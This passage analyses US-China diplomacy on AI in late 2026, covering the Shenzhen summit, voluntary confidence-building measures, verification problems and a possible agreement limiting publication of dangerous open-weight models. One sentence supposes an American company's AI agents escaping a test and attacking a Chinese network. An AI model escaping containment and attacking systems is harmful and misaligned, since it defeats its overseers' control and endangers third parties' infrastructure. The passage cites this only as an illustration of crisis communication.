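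Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

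The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a clear change from his position in September, but he did not say what they would contain, when they would begin or how they would work. The presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

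War on the Rocks describes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other. The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could use a similar channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack.

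Such measures are not a treaty, because they don't oblige anyone to give anything up. If a Chinese company published a model far more dangerous than Kimi K3, neither the company nor China would break any promise that the two governments have announced. A state that makes anthrax weapons, by contrast, breaks a legal promise under the Biological Weapons Convention. That convention is a treaty even though it has no inspectors, so the measures' lack of verification is a separate weakness. Without verification, a president who wanted to hold back American models could not show Congress that China was doing the same.

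Governments can also drop voluntary measures easily. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks adds that the talks can become an end in themselves, but that a rival's departure from agreed practices can give early warning of trouble.

For open models, advance notice would probably be the most useful voluntary measure. If each government warned the other before one of its companies published a model that was good at hacking, software companies could fix some security flaws first. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened five years before the NPT, so small steps can come before a treaty, but many have led to nothing larger.

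### The interest both governments share

The United States and China compete, but neither gains if a terrorist group obtains a model that can help it make a pathogen. Both governments seem to recognise this. China said in its account of the September summit that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Beijing's draft export ban covers tools for attacking critical infrastructure, and Bessent complains about criminals using Chinese models.

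Nuclear history supports this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads aimed at each other when they wrote the NPT, but both preferred a world with fewer nuclear states. In 2004 all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, voted for Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. A comparable AI agreement could let rival states train whatever models they liked and forbid only publishing those that failed tests for a few extreme dangers. Each state could test the others' published models itself.

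States should find it easier to agree on biological weapons than on cyber-attacks, because they have a stronger shared interest in preventing them. An epidemic would not stop at a border, whereas governments sometimes tolerate hackers who attack their rivals. However, the clearest evidence of danger from open-weight models so far concerns hacking.

A limit on publishing would also restrict China more than the United States, because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open and the strongest American ones mostly closed. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously more advanced chips. But Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump said afterwards that he would be content to sell China no chips at all. Trading chips for restraint would also speed up the training of the next Chinese models, which the controls are supposed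 to slow.

Other countries might see such a deal as a new cartel, because the United States and China would keep the strongest models for themselves and decide which ones everyone else could have. Without something valuable in exchange, a government such as Brazil's or Indonesia's would have little reason to stop a local developer from publishing a model that the two powers wanted to suppress.
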